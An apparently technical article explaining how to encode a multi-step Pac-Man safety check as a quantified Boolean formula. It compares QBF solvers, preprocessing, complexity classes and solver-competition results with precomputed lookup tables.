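The usual remedy is a guard, a condition that restricts a quantifier to the legal values. Write $T(s_0,a_0,s_1)$ for "$s_1$ can follow $s_0$ and $a_0$", $L(s_1,a_1)$ for "$a_1$ is legal in $s_1$", and $F$ for the rest of the formula. The two guarded quantifiers are

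$$\forall s_1:\ \bigl(T(s_0,a_0,s_1)\rightarrow F\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists a_1:\ \bigl(L(s_1,a_1)\land F\bigr).$$

A guard, which restricts a quantified variable to legal values, is attached with an implication under a universal quantifier and with "and" under an existential one. If an implication were used under "there exists", the controller could make the formula true by choosing an illegal action. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues avoid the guard on actions by allowing every action in every state and sending the illegal ones to an extra sink state. For a safety check, the sink has to count as unsafe, because otherwise the controller could pass the check by taking an illegal action such as walking into a wall.

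There is also a way to avoid the guard on next states. Add chance bits $u_t$ that select one of the possible outcomes, make only these universal, and let the transition rule determine the next state:

$$\forall u_1\,\exists s_1,a_1\,\forall u_2\,\exists s_2,a_2\cdots\forall u_h\,\exists s_h.$$

The rules must leave exactly one possible $s_1$ for each combination of $s_0$, $a_0$ and $u_1$, so that "there exists $s_1$" doesn't let the controller pick the outcome. If a missing clause leaves two, the solver can use the harmless one, and the formula may accept an unsafe action. If contradictory clauses leave none, the formula rejects safe actions.

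In the example, each action has at most two outcomes, so one chance bit per step is enough. For r at A, let $u_1$ lead to C when false and to D when true. At D, let a true chance bit lead to X under either action. When an action has only one outcome, both values of the bit lead to it.

The number of outcomes often isn't a power of two. For example, a ghost at a crossing has three legal moves, but two bits have four combinations. The fourth combination can repeat one of the three moves. This would distort the probabilities, but it leaves the support unchanged.

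### Transition and safety clauses

Each possible transition becomes an implication. For example, if the controller is at D, plays l, and $u_2$ is true, the next state is X:

$$(\neg x_1\land b_1\land c_1\land\neg a_1\land u_2)\rightarrow(x_2\land\neg b_2\land\neg c_2).$$

An implication of this kind splits into one clause for each bit of the next state:

$$\begin{aligned}&(x_1\lor\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor a_1\lor\neg u_2\lor x_2)\\&(x_1\lor\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor a_1\lor\neg u_2\lor\neg b_2)\\&(x_1\lor\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor a_1\lor\neg u_2\lor\neg c_2)\end{aligned}$$

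The model has 11 transitions out of the safe states, so one step takes 33 clauses. Each further step repeats these clauses with new indices, so the formula grows linearly with $h$. Safety adds one clause, $\neg x_t$, for each time $t$. The model needs no rules for what happens after X, since a path that reaches X has already failed.

The Pac-Man formula also has clauses for the game rules and clauses for safety. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give this example of a game rule: if Pac-Man is at $(x,y)$ and plays $a$, he must be at $(x',y')$ at the next step. The safety clauses require that he is never at the same position as a ghost.

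With positions in binary, "not equal" means that at least one of the 8 bits differs, which is not a clause. One could write a separate clause for each of the 189 squares, saying that Pac-Man and the ghost aren't both there. A shorter way is to add an auxiliary variable $d_i$ for each bit, which may be true only if Pac-Man's bit $m_i$ differs from the ghost's bit $g_i$:

$$(\neg d_i\lor m_i\lor g_i)\land(\neg d_i\lor\neg m_i\lor\neg g_i).$$

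A final clause, $d_1\lor\dots\lor d_8$, requires at least one difference. This encoding takes 17 clauses per ghost and time step instead of 189. The general method is the Tseitin transformation, which adds an existential variable for each intermediate result of a formula. These variables must be quantified after the variables they depend on, so here they can join the block that contains $s_t$.

Comparing positions at the end of each step can miss a collision. If everyone moves in the same step, Pac-Man and a ghost can swap squares in a corridor without ending a step on the same square. If the game counts this swap as contact, the formula needs an extra condition to exclude it.

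### The file that the solver reads

Most solvers read a text format called QDIMACS, in which numbers stand for variables. Suppose we want to know whether r at A is safe for two steps. Filling in $s_0=\text{A}$ and $a_0=\text{r}$ removes most of the clauses. Neither action can reach X in the first step, so $x_1$ isn't needed, and nothing depends on $b_2$ or $c_2$ because the formula ends there. If we number $u_1,b_1,c_1,a_1,u_2,x_2$ from 1 to 6, the whole question fits in eleven lines:

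```
p cnf 6 6
a 1 0
e 2 3 4 0
a 5 0
e 6 0
2 0
-3 1 0
3 -1 0
2 -3 -4 6 0
-2 -3 -5 6 0
-6 0
```

The first line gives the number of variables and clauses. The next four lines are the quantifier blocks, with "a" for "for all" and "e" for "there exists". The remaining lines are the clauses, where a minus sign means "not" and a zero ends the line. The first three clauses encode that the controller lands in C or D depending on $u_1$. The next two encode that r at B leads to X, as does a true $u_2$ at D. The last clause encodes the safety requirement.

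The formula is false, which agrees with the earlier hand calculation. For action l, the clauses `-2 0` and `3 0` replace the first three clauses, so the clause count in the first line drops to 5 and the formula becomes true.

A mistake in a longer file is hard to notice when the solver returns only "true" or "false". Shaik and van de Pol (2023), in *Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid (extended version)*, say that encoding two-player games is error-prone and describe a way to test an encoding. Some tools can produce a certificate for a true formula, which is a set of functions that compute the existential variables from the universal ones. The certificate contains a winning strategy, so a person can play against it and check whether its moves obey the rules.

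### Counting the quantifier blocks

With $a_0$ fixed, each step adds one universal block for chance and one existential block for the new state and the next action. The formula therefore has $2h$ blocks and $2h-1$ alternations. For example, it has 4 blocks for $h=2$, 6 for $h=3$ and 20 for $h=10$.

The original condition ends with $\forall s_h$ and has only $2h-1$ blocks. The additional final block contains the last state and any auxiliary variables. A guarded encoding with universal next states usually has this block too, because its auxiliary variables must come after $s_h$.

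Some solvers accept QCIR, a format that describes the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates instead of clauses. In QCIR, gates can compute each state from the earlier choices, so the states need no variables and the formula again has $2h-1$ blocks. This removes only the last block, and each further step still adds two blocks.

Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl (2026), in *The QBF Gallery 2023*, list 7 to 15 quantifier alternations for a family of tic-tac-toe formulas, while Peyrer and Pulina list 6 to 14 for formulas from the same family. The counts for several other families also differ by one, so *The QBF Gallery 2023* appears to count quantifier blocks rather than the alternations between them. By Peyrer and Pulina's count, a Pac-Man check has 5 alternations for $h=3$ and 19 for $h=10$. Their benchmarks also include formulas with up to 72 alternations, which encode whether a player can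 get full marks in a game within a given number of steps.

### Illegal moves by the opponent

With guarded next states, most combinations of the universal bits are illegal. In the small Pac-Man grid, the positions of four ghosts take 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion combinations. Each ghost has at most three legal moves, so at most 81 of these combinations can follow any given one.

In *The Achilles' Heel of QBF*, Ansótegui, Gomes and Selman (2005) identified this kind of excess as a key difficulty in using QBF for problems with several agents. They found that QBF solvers often explore a much larger space than that of the original problem, which didn't happen when SAT solvers planned for a single agent.

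An illegal move affects the solver differently depending on which side makes it. If the existential side makes one, some clause becomes false and the solver can abandon that line of play at once. An illegal move by the universal side should make the whole formula true, because the opponent has broken the rules. But a set of clauses is true only if every clause is true, and the clauses for the rest of the game are still unsettled, so the solver may go on assigning moves in a game that should already be over.

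Early encodings used indicator variables that are true when the opponent has made an illegal move. Each later clause includes an indicator, so an illegal move makes all of these clauses true. Mayer-Eichberger and Saffidine (2020) object in *Positional Games and QBF* that this lengthens the clauses and makes it harder for the solver to derive forced values. Their "corrective" encoding replaces an illegal move with a legal one.

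The encoding was designed for positional games such as tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which players take turns claiming free cells. Universal bits give the number of the opponent's cell in binary. For each cell $v$, a clause requires the opponent to claim $v$ if the bits encode $v$, the game is still running and $v$ is free. On a tic-tac-toe board with three cells already claimed, four bits have 16 combinations, of which six encode a free cell, three encode a claimed one and seven encode no cell at all. None of these clauses applies to the ten illegal combinations. Other clauses still require the opponent to claim exactly one free cell, so the solver can choose the opponent's cell in those cases.

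This doesn't change the answer in the first player's favor, because the formula must also hold for the six legal combinations, which cover every move the opponent has. If the first player can win against all of them, she can also win against whichever one the solver picks as a substitute.

For one game on a 5 by 5 board, the corrective encoding has 60 universal variables, 4,649 existential variables and 12,490 clauses. An earlier encoding with indicators has 300, 21,056 and 53,589, respectively. Much of the difference in universal variables arises because the corrective encoding numbers the cells in binary, which takes 5 bits for each of the opponent's 12 moves, while one bit per cell takes 25. Both encodings have 25 quantifier blocks, so they have the same number of quantifier alternations.

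Correcting an illegal move is harder in games where pieces move and capture, because whether a move is legal depends on what stands on the neighbouring squares. There may even be no legal move to substitute, as in Domineering, where a player who can't place a domino on the board loses. Shaik and van de Pol cover such games with a general encoding that keeps the indicators and places them directly after each opponent move. The rest of the game has to satisfy the rules only if the indicators show that the move was legal.

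They also avoid writing the rules separately for every square. An ordinary encoding of a 5 by 4 board needs 40 bits per time step, two for each square. Their encoding uses only two bits per time step, which describe a single unspecified square whose coordinates are universal variables near the end of the prefix. Since the formula must hold for all coordinates, it describes the whole board. This adds a quantifier alternation, as *Implicit State and Goals in QBF Encodings for Positional Games (extended version)* (2023) notes for a similar encoding. A Pac-Man safety check would gain little from this, because its state consists of a few positions rather than the contents of a whole board.

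The chance bits in Pac-Man serve the same purpose as the corrective encoding in positional games. Two bits for each of the four ghosts make 8 universal bits per step, and each of their 256 combinations stands for a legal joint move. The formula needs no indicators as long as every ghost always has a legal move.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a set of actions

The formula so far tests one action, but the planner needs the whole set of safe actions. The simplest way to compute this set is to evaluate the formula for each action and keep the actions for which it is true. The software that accompanies Chakraborty's thesis computes its set of permitted actions this way, testing each available action against a formula.

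The other possibility is to leave $a_0$ free. The truth of a formula with free variables, called an open QBF, depends on the values of those variables. Here the values that make it true are exactly the safe actions. Not all solvers accept free variables, so Heisinger and colleagues bound them with "there exists" at the front of the formula. This changes the question from which actions are safe to whether any action is safe, and brings the number of blocks to $2h+1$.

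If the solver also returns the value it found for $a_0$, the program can recover the full set of actions that guarantee safety. It records the action, adds a clause that excludes it, and queries the solver again until the answer is "false". An incremental solver can reuse some of what it derived in earlier queries, since each new query only adds an excluding clause.

If Pac-Man has four actions, testing each one separately always takes four queries. Enumeration takes one query if no action is safe, two if one is safe, three if two are safe, and four otherwise. The saving in work is smaller than the saving in queries, because the final query has to show that all the remaining actions are unsafe, which would otherwise take several separate tests.

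Separate tests can also run in parallel, and they work with any solver that answers yes or no. If one test runs out of time, the program can treat that action as unsafe and still use the other answers. For four actions, these advantages probably outweigh the queries that enumeration would save. Enumeration makes more sense when there are hundreds of actions and only a few are safe.

Either way, the program can first run the check with a smaller $h$. An action that fails for one step also fails for three, so the program doesn't need to build the longer formula for it.

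### Shrinking the Pac-Man model first

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues reduced the number of variables in the formula by leaving out the food pills and any ghost too far away to matter. The planner still needs the pills to calculate rewards.

Chakraborty justifies leaving out the pills with a bisimulation, a way of grouping states that behave alike. He puts two states in the same group if Pac-Man and the ghosts are in the same positions in both, wherever the remaining pills are. In a bisimulation, two states in the same group must be both losing or both not losing, and each action must have the same probability of leading from either state into any given group. Both conditions hold because a loss depends only on the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the ghosts' moves don't depend on the pills.

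Equivalent states therefore have the same safe actions. Two equivalent states are either both unsafe or both safe at the current step, so either both belong to $W_0$ or neither does. Suppose the same holds for $W_{h-1}$. Each action leads from both states into the same groups, so its outcomes all lie in $W_{h-1}$ from both states or from neither. The probabilities needn't match, as long as the same groups are possible. With 25 pills in the game, the reduction saves up to 25 bits per time step.

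The last pill is an exception because eating it wins the game, and after that no ghost can catch Pac-Man. A model without pills leaves this out, so it may reject a winning move because a ghost could have reached him one step later. The mistake is on the side of caution, but it can make Pac-Man miss a win. The program needs a special rule for the last pill to avoid this.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues state without proof that distant ghosts can be ignored, but the proof is short. Pac-Man and a ghost each move at most one square per step, so the distance between them shrinks by at most two. A ghost more than $2h$ squares away therefore can't touch him within $h$ steps. The limit is 6 squares for $h=3$ and 20 for $h=10$. The program can add the horizontal and vertical distances instead of calculating the walking distance through the maze. This sum never exceeds the walking distance, so a ghost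 can safely be ignored if the sum is more than $2h$.

Leaving out such a ghost doesn't change the safe action set, because the other ghosts' possible moves depend only on their own positions and Pac-Man's. Each omitted ghost removes 10 state bits and 2 universal bits per step. Since the distances change with every move, the program has to recompute which ghosts to include at each node of the search tree.

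If the model left out the ghosts' last moves, it would let a ghost turn around in the middle of a corridor. Every action that passed the check would still be safe, since the modelled ghosts could make every move the real ones can. But the check would also reject some safe moves, such as following closely behind a ghost that can't turn back.

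## How do solvers decide the formula, and what makes it expensive?

The formula for action r at A has only six variables, so a program could settle it by trying every combination of values. A three-step check in the small Pac-Man grid already has 24 chance bits and well over a hundred existential variables. Solvers therefore need ways to rule out many combinations at once. Three of these methods are easiest to compare on the small formula, whose prefix is $\forall u_1\,\exists b_1 c_1 a_1\,\forall u_2\,\exists x_2$ and whose clauses are:

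| No. | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b_1$ | the next state is C or D |
| 2 | $\neg c_1\lor u_1$ | if $u_1$ is false, it is C |
| 3 | $c_1\lor\neg u_1$ | if $u_1$ is true, it is D |
| 4 | $b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor\neg a_1\lor x_2$ | r at B leads to X |
| 5 | $\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor\neg u_2\lor x_2$ | a true $u_2$ at D leads to X |
| 6 | $\neg x_2$ | X is forbidden |

Solver developers often describe a QBF as a game. The existential player sets the existential variables and tries to make the formula true, and the universal player sets the universal variables and tries to make it false. In a safety check, the controller is the existential player and chance is the universal player. The existential player also sets the state bits, but the clauses allow only one way to do so.

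### Expansion guided by counterexamples

A solver can remove "for all $u$" by writing the rest of the formula twice, once with $u$ true and once with $u$ false, and joining the copies with "and". Each copy needs its own version of the later existential variables, since their values may depend on $u$. With 8 chance bits per step, a full expansion of a three-step Pac-Man check would contain $256^3$ copies of the last block, or about 17 million.

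The solver RAReQS, presented in *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (Janota, Klieber and colleagues, 2012), avoids making most of these copies. It handles one quantifier block at a time and collects replies by the opposing player. It looks for a move that beats all the replies collected so far, then for a new reply that beats this move. If there is no such reply, the move wins. Otherwise RAReQS adds the reply and tries again. If no move beats all the collected replies, the player to move loses. Each search is itself a QBF, which RAReQS solves in the same way until only one block is left for an ordinary SAT solver.

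On the formula for r, a run could go like this:

1. The collection is empty, so any move by chance will do. RAReQS tries $u_1$ = false, which leads to C. The controller can reply by playing l at C, and no value of $u_2$ harms it. RAReQS adds this reply.
2. Chance now needs a move that beats the reply. It picks $u_1$ = true, which leads to D, so the bits for C break clause 3.
3. RAReQS looks for a new reply by the controller and tries l at D. Chance answers with $u_2$ = true, which leads to X.
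4. A SAT solver looks for any state and action that survive $u_2$ = true. There are none, because clauses 1 and 3 fix the state as D and clauses 5 and 6 then contradict each other. Chance wins, and r is unsafe.

At D, the single value $u_2$ = true defeated both actions. RAReQS saves work whenever a few outcomes are enough to decide the question.

In the basic version of the algorithm no move or reply repeats, so the loop for a block $X$ followed by a block $Y$ runs at most $\min(2^{|X|},2^{|Y|})$ times. For a Pac-Man check, this limits the outermost loop to 256 rounds. The memory is a bigger problem. If the loop at recursion level $i$ runs $n_i$ times, the partly expanded formula at level $k$ can reach a size of

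$$O(n_1\times n_2\times\dots\times n_k\times|\phi|),$$

where $|\phi|$ is the size of the original. Ten rounds at each of three levels give up to a thousand copies, and at six levels a million. To limit this growth, Janota and colleagues keep the copies as separate subgames that one move has to win simultaneously, instead of merging them into one large formula. Even so, the worst case remains exponential.

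### Search with learned clauses and cubes

DepQBF extends the method of modern SAT solvers. It combines backtracking search with clause and cube learning (Lonsing and Egly, *Evaluating QBF Solvers*, 2018). The solver assigns values to variables and works out which other values those assignments force. When an assignment makes a clause false, the solver derives a new clause that records the cause, so that it doesn't fail again for the same reason.

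The derivations use a proof system called Q-resolution, which has two rules. Resolution combines a clause containing an existential variable with a clause containing its negation, and drops that variable. Reduction deletes a universal literal from a clause if every existential variable in the clause comes earlier in the prefix. Chance sets the literal after those existential variables have their values, so it can always make the literal false.

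For r, the two rules settle the formula without any guessing:

- resolving clauses 5 and 6 gives $\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1\lor\neg u_2$;
- reduction deletes $\neg u_2$, which leaves $\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1$;
- resolving with clause 1 gives $\neg c_1$, and resolving that with clause 3 gives $\neg u_1$;
- reduction deletes $\neg u_1$ and leaves the empty clause, which is always false.

The clause $\neg b_1\lor\neg c_1$ means that the controller must not be in D after one step. Backward recursion found the same fact when it removed D from $W_1$, and it can use that result wherever D comes up. The solver, however, has learned the fact only for time 1. A longer formula uses different variables, $b_2$ and $c_2$, for D at time 2, so the solver has to derive the corresponding clause again.

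When an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the solver learns a cube, a set of literals joined by "and". A cube describes a situation in which the controller has already won. For action l, the clauses force $b_1$ = false, $c_1$ = true, $x_2$ = false and $a_1$ = false, and these four values satisfy every clause whatever the chance outcome. A reduction rule removes an existential literal from a cube if the cube contains no universal literal quantified after it. This cube has no universal literals, so the rule removes all four literals, and the resulting empty cube proves the formula true.

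Cubes could save a lot of work in Pac-Man if one cube covered every move of a ghost that doesn't matter. Clause form makes this difficult because a cube has to satisfy every clause, including those that move the irrelevant ghost. If that ghost has two possible next squares, the cube contains only one of them and can satisfy the clause for the other only by including a value for the chance bit. The solver then needs another cube for the bit's other value. This is a good reason to leave distant ghosts out of the formula instead of relying on the solver to determine that they are harmless.

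### Clausal abstraction

CAQE, which dates from 2015, uses one SAT solver for each quantifier block. The solvers pass on which clauses the earlier blocks have left unsatisfied, rather than the values of the variables. A good assignment satisfies many clauses in an existential block and few in a universal block. CAQE skips any assignment that is no better than one that has already failed. In an existential block, this is any assignment that leaves at least the same clauses unsatisfied, and in a universal block, any that leaves no additional clause unsatisfied.

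*Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* (Beyersdorff, 2026) describes how CAQE uses failed attempts to constrain later ones. An auxiliary variable for each clause records whether the clause is still open. When the existential player's attempt fails, CAQE adds a refinement clause requiring the next attempt to satisfy at least one clause that the failed attempt left open. When the universal player's attempt fails, the next attempt must leave open at least one clause that the failed attempt satisfied.

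Suppose CAQE starts on r with $u_1$ = false, which satisfies clause 3. The controller's block then encodes C and satisfies clauses 1, 2, 4 and 5. Setting $x_2$ to false satisfies clause 6, so chance's attempt fails. Its next attempt must leave clause 3 open, so $u_1$ must be true.

The controller's block now encodes D and, say, action l. This satisfies clauses 1, 3 and 4 but leaves 5 and 6 open. Chance sets $u_2$ to true, and clauses 5 and 6 then require $x_2$ to be both true and false. The controller therefore needs an assignment that satisfies one of these two clauses. Changing its action from l to r doesn't help because $a_1$ occurs in neither, so CAQE doesn't test r at D separately. Changing the state bits would leave clause 1 or 3 unsatisfied, and no later variable could satisfy it, so the formula is false.

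In Pac-Man, this comparison could let the solver use one test for two moves that leave the same clauses open. But different moves usually put Pac-Man on different squares, so they leave different clauses open even when neither guarantees safety.

### What theory shows about CAQE

Versions of CAQE have won the main clause-form track at every QBF evaluation since 2017, but until recently there was little theory to explain their success. Beyersdorff models each run of the basic algorithm as a proof and counts each call to a SAT solver as a single step, so the results concern difficulty caused by the quantifiers, not by the propositional reasoning.

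For formulas with a bounded number of alternations, Q-resolution with the same free SAT calls can reproduce any proof of falsity from basic CAQE with at most polynomial overhead, and on some formulas its proofs are exponentially shorter. This result applies to safety checks of any fixed depth. After a simple preprocessing step, search of the kind DepQBF performs can also imitate basic CAQE on formulas that have three quantifier blocks and begin with "there exists", and with cube learning it is exponentially faster on some of them. This second result applies only to the one-step safety check in which "there exists" binds the first action.

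Beyersdorff also shows how to extract a winning strategy from a run, so a run must be at least as long as the number of different moves in a smallest winning strategy, added up over the blocks. For an unsafe action in Pac-Man, this lower bound is weak. It is at most 768 for three steps, because chance has at most 256 bit patterns per step. The bound is stronger for a safe action because the existential blocks contain the states as well as the actions, so CAQE has to cover every different position that the ghosts can bring about while Pac-Man follows a safe strategy. This suggests that confirming a safe action can take much longer than rejecting an unsafe one.

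Another measure, called CAQE width, gives a lower bound on the length of a proof. Raising the width to the number of switches from "there exists" to "for all" gives an upper bound. A safety check has $h-1$ such switches, so the exponent is 2 for $h=3$ and 9 for $h=10$. The proof for a ten-step check may be shorter than the upper bound, but the bound shows how much proof length could grow with $h$.

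The analysis does not contradict CAQE's record in competitions, because it leaves out two features of the real solver. First, CAQE's SAT solvers return the open clauses that caused a failure ("failed assumptions"), so the refinement clauses can be shorter and exclude more assignments. Second, CAQE reuses refinements from one part of the search in later parts. Beyersdorff attributes CAQE's practical strength to these features and to its heavy use of fast SAT solvers.

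### Simplifying the formula first

A preprocessor rewrites a formula into a simpler one with the same truth value. It removes redundant clauses and literals, fills in forced values and may eliminate variables. If it eliminates all the variables in a block, the blocks on either side merge because they have the same quantifier, so the formula loses two alternations.

A preprocessor would decide the small formula without calling a solver. Clause 6 forces $x_2$ to be false, which removes the last block. Reduction then deletes $u_2$ from clause 5, and the remaining steps are those of the Q-resolution proof above.

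Preprocessing also shrinks larger formulas considerably. Lonsing and Egly applied the preprocessor Bloqqer to 437 formulas and reduced the average number of blocks from 29 to 10. In one case, the number fell from 1,061 to 19. The preprocessor HQSpre cut the average from 24 to 14 on a different selection of formulas. Bloqqer helped some solvers and hurt others. RAReQS went from 126 solved formulas to 175 and CAQE from 126 to 169, but DepQBF dropped from 115 to 102 and GhostQ from 145 to 82. GhostQ reconstructs the circuit structure behind the clauses, and simplification probably destroyed some of the structure it relies on.

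Preprocessing also takes time. In the 2026 comparison by Peyrer and Pulina, the preprocessor Bloqqer took about 19 seconds per formula on average. Most of these formulas are larger than one for a safety check, but preprocessing that took anywhere near that long would be too slow for a planner that runs a check at every node.

The program that builds a safety check can use the maze's layout to reduce some of this work. A ghost in a corridor can't turn around, so it has only one legal move until it reaches a crossing. If no ghost can be at a crossing when it moves at step $t$, the chance bits $u_t$ have no effect. The program can then leave them out and merge the existential blocks on either side. As a result, a ten-step check in a maze with long corridors may need far fewer than 20 blocks.

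### How hard the question is in theory

Computer scientists classify these problems with the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with NP and coNP. NP contains questions of the form "is there a solution?", where a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and coNP contains questions of the form "do all candidates pass?". Each higher level allows one more quantifier alternation. Lonsing and Egly note that deciding a formula in clause form with $k$ alternations is complete for level $k+1$, so it is as hard as any problem on that level.

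A safety check has $2h-1$ alternations in clause form, which puts it at level $2h$ of the polynomial hierarchy. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because the values in the final block follow from the earlier choices. Without that block, the question belongs to level $2h-1$. For $h=1$ that is coNP, because a single bad outcome is enough to show that an action is unsafe.

This classification assumes that the model may have a huge number of actions and outcomes. If both numbers have a fixed limit and $h$ is fixed too, the number of paths also has a fixed, though possibly enormous, limit, and a program can check them all in polynomial time. Pac-Man, for example, has at most four moves and 81 joint replies by the ghosts.

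When $h$ is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, even with two actions and two outcomes per step. (This assumes that $h$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model's description.) It needs only polynomial memory because a program can explore the tree one path at a time. To see that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, take an arbitrary QBF

$$\forall x_1\exists y_1\cdots\forall x_n\exists y_n:\ F.$$

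Any QBF can be encoded as a decision process whose state records the bits chosen so far. At each step, chance sets the next $x$, and the controller's next action sets the next $y$. Once all the bits have values, the state is unsafe if $F$ is false. The opening action has no effect of its own, and it is safe for $n+1$ steps exactly when the QBF is true. A fast method for every safety check could therefore decide every QBF quickly.

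The problem is hard because the input describes the process compactly. In this construction, a short set of rules defines a process with more than $2^{2n}$ states. If the input is an explicit list of states and transitions, backward recursion solves the problem for all states in time proportional to $h$ times the number of transitions. For the five-state model, which has 11 transitions out of its safe states, a ten-step check takes at most 110 look-ups. A program that records the round in which it removes each state needs only one pass over the transitions and can then read off the answer for any $h$.

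So there is no theoretical reason to expect a model with few states to be hard. No known method is fast for every compactly described model, and whether the difficulty can be easily avoided depends on the size of the state space.

### What solver comparisons found

Lonsing and Egly compared 11 solvers on formulas from a 2017 competition. Of the 523 formulas, 62% had at most three blocks, so the overall ranking mostly reflected performance on formulas with few alternations. They set aside the formulas that Bloqqer could decide or reduce to plain SAT problems, then grouped the remaining 437 by number of blocks. The table shows the percentage of each group that each solver decided within 30 minutes, without preprocessing. It includes the five solvers that did best in at least one row.

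| Blocks | Formulas | Rev-Qfun | GhostQ | CAQE | Heretic | DepQBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 27% | 51% | 8% | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 215 | 47% | 41% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| 4–10 | 63 | 40% | 6% | 40% | 54% | 22% |
| 11–20 | 36 | 17% | 8% | 28% | 31% | 56% |
| 21 or more | 60 | 42% | 28% | 50% | 42% | 47% |

Rev-Qfun, an extension of RAReQS that uses machine learning, solved the most formulas overall, with 174. But it solved only 6 of the 36 formulas with 11 to 20 blocks, while DepQBF solved 20. Heretic, which combines expansion with clauses learned by DepQBF, did best on formulas with 4 to 10 blocks. A Pac-Man check has 6 blocks for $h=3$ and 20 for $h=10$, so these figures suggest that the best solver for a short lookahead might not be the best for a long one. The solvers have changed since then, and the groups with many blocks are small, so the table is a better reason to test several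 solvers than to choose a particular one.

The formulas in the 2026 Gallery are closer to the safety check. Two families, Connect Four and general games, encode games in which one side must have a good reply to every move by the other. The general game formulas, from He, Saffidine and Thielscher, come from a language for describing the rules of arbitrary games. They have 24 to 72 alternations in their original form and 10 to 48 after Bloqqer. Peyrer and Pulina report how many submitted formulas in each family remained undecided by every solver:

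| Family | Alternations | Submitted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic programs | 1 | 66 | 0 |
| Product configurations | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Synthesis of small controllers | 2 | 115 | 35 |
| Connect Four | 6–24 | 170 | 27 |
| General games | 10–72 | 152 | 37 |

The number of alternations alone doesn't predict difficulty. The solvers failed on 45% of the product configuration formulas, which have a single alternation, but on only 16% of the Connect Four formulas. Size explains only part of this, though the configuration formulas are by far the largest. Another family, on finding patterns in automata, was the hardest in the clause-form track, although it has only two alternations and an unremarkable number of variables and clauses. Peyrer and Pulina found no strong link between any of these statistics and difficulty.

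Games with similar numbers of alternations can also differ in difficulty. In the 2023 Gallery, Heisinger and colleagues report that solvers decided all 30 selected tic-tac-toe formulas in circuit form, which had between 7 and 15 quantifier blocks. For Connect Four and the pawn game Breakthrough, with 7 to 21 blocks, they left 8 of 24 undecided. Those 24 formulas had, on average, about twice as many variables as the tic-tac-toe formulas.

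For the main clause-form track in 2026, Peyrer and Pulina selected 306 formulas and gave each solver 15 minutes per formula. CAQE with Bloqqer won by solving 154. DepQBF and CAQE each solved 138 on their own, and RAReQS solved 72. Together, all the admitted solvers solved 188. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 gigabytes made almost no difference, so the main limit on these solvers was time.

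When Peyrer and Pulina ran Bloqqer first, the totals rose to 163 for CAQE, 159 for DepQBF and 100 for RAReQS. These totals include 34 formulas that Bloqqer decided by itself, so part of the gain came from Bloqqer alone.

The organisers also found wrong answers. On one Connect Four formula, 13 solver configurations returned "true" and six returned "false". DepQBF produced a proof that the formula was true, and the organisers disqualified the six. The developers of one of these solvers later traced the fault to a particular build of the HQSpre preprocessor. In a shield, a wrong "false" would discard a safe action, but the opposite error would let an unsafe one through, so a safety-critical program should request a certificate and check it.

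The Connect Four results are only partly comparable to Pac-Man. The Connect Four formulas have 20 to 26 universal variables on average, about as many as the 24 chance bits of a three-step Pac-Man check, but a ten-step check has 80. A Pac-Man state is also smaller. It takes a few dozen bits, while a Connect Four position has 42 cells that may each be empty or hold either player's disc. The biggest difference is the time limit. A formula that takes 10 minutes counts as solved in the Gallery, but a planner that runs many checks before each move needs answers in a fraction of a second. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues kept to three steps in their Pac-Man experiments.

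The Gallery also compares QBF solvers only with each other. In 1988, James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four from the empty board with programs written for that game. General-purpose solvers still fail on some formulas that cover only a limited number of Connect Four moves. Writing the rules as a formula is convenient, but solving it can be much slower than running a program written for the game.

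### Enumerating paths or filling in a table

A program can also check safety without a formula by enumerating the possible moves and replies. With at most four moves for Pac-Man and 81 joint replies by the ghosts, each step has up to 324 branches. Direct enumeration is feasible for three steps ($h=3$), which give up to about 34 million paths, but ten steps ($h=10$) give up to about $10^{25}$, which is far too many to enumerate.

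These figures are worst cases. Ghosts have three legal moves only at crossings, and if just one of the four is at a crossing, there are 12 branches instead of 324. A program can also reject an action at the first ghost reply that defeats it, and stop trying other actions once it finds a safe one. If it always tried a safe action first, confirming a given first move would require checking $81^3$ paths for $h=3$, or about 530,000. For $h=10$, it would still require checking about $10^{19}$.

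Storing results helps much more. Many paths lead to the same position with the same number of steps left, and the answer depends only on the position and the steps left. A program that stores each answer examines a position at most once for each number of steps left, so the number of different positions limits the work, however many paths there are.

That number can be small. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2023) reports that ignoring the food reduces the 9 by 21 grid from about $10^{16}$ states to $10^7$. According to the paper, model checkers, which are programs that verify properties of explicit or compactly stored models, can typically handle up to $10^8$ states, so the grid without food is small enough to solve completely.

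Ten rounds of backward recursion would fill a table of safe actions in about five minutes, by a rough estimate. With $10^7$ states and at most 324 transitions from each, one round examines at most about 3 billion transitions, which takes about half a minute at 100 million per second. The table needs four bits per state for one value of $h$, or 5 megabytes in all. With one byte per action, it can record the largest $h$ for which each action is safe, which takes 40 megabytes. Every check during play is then a single look-up, at any node of the search tree.

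If these assumptions are roughly right, a table should easily beat a QBF solver on this grid. The solver starts again for each position and, within each formula, derives the same facts again at different time steps, whereas the table stores them once for the whole game. The table takes only a few minutes to compute, which hardly matters if Pac-Man plays thousands of moves in the same maze.

Building part of the model at decision time is a compromise, but it can still be slow. Chakraborty and colleagues used the model checker Storm to examine only the positions reachable from the current one. An eight-step check at the root of the search tree added 8 seconds to each decision, which was too slow to repeat at every node. Storm computed the highest probability of staying safe after each action, which is harder than giving a yes or no answer, so the timing doesn't directly measure how long a program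 would take to find the safe action set.

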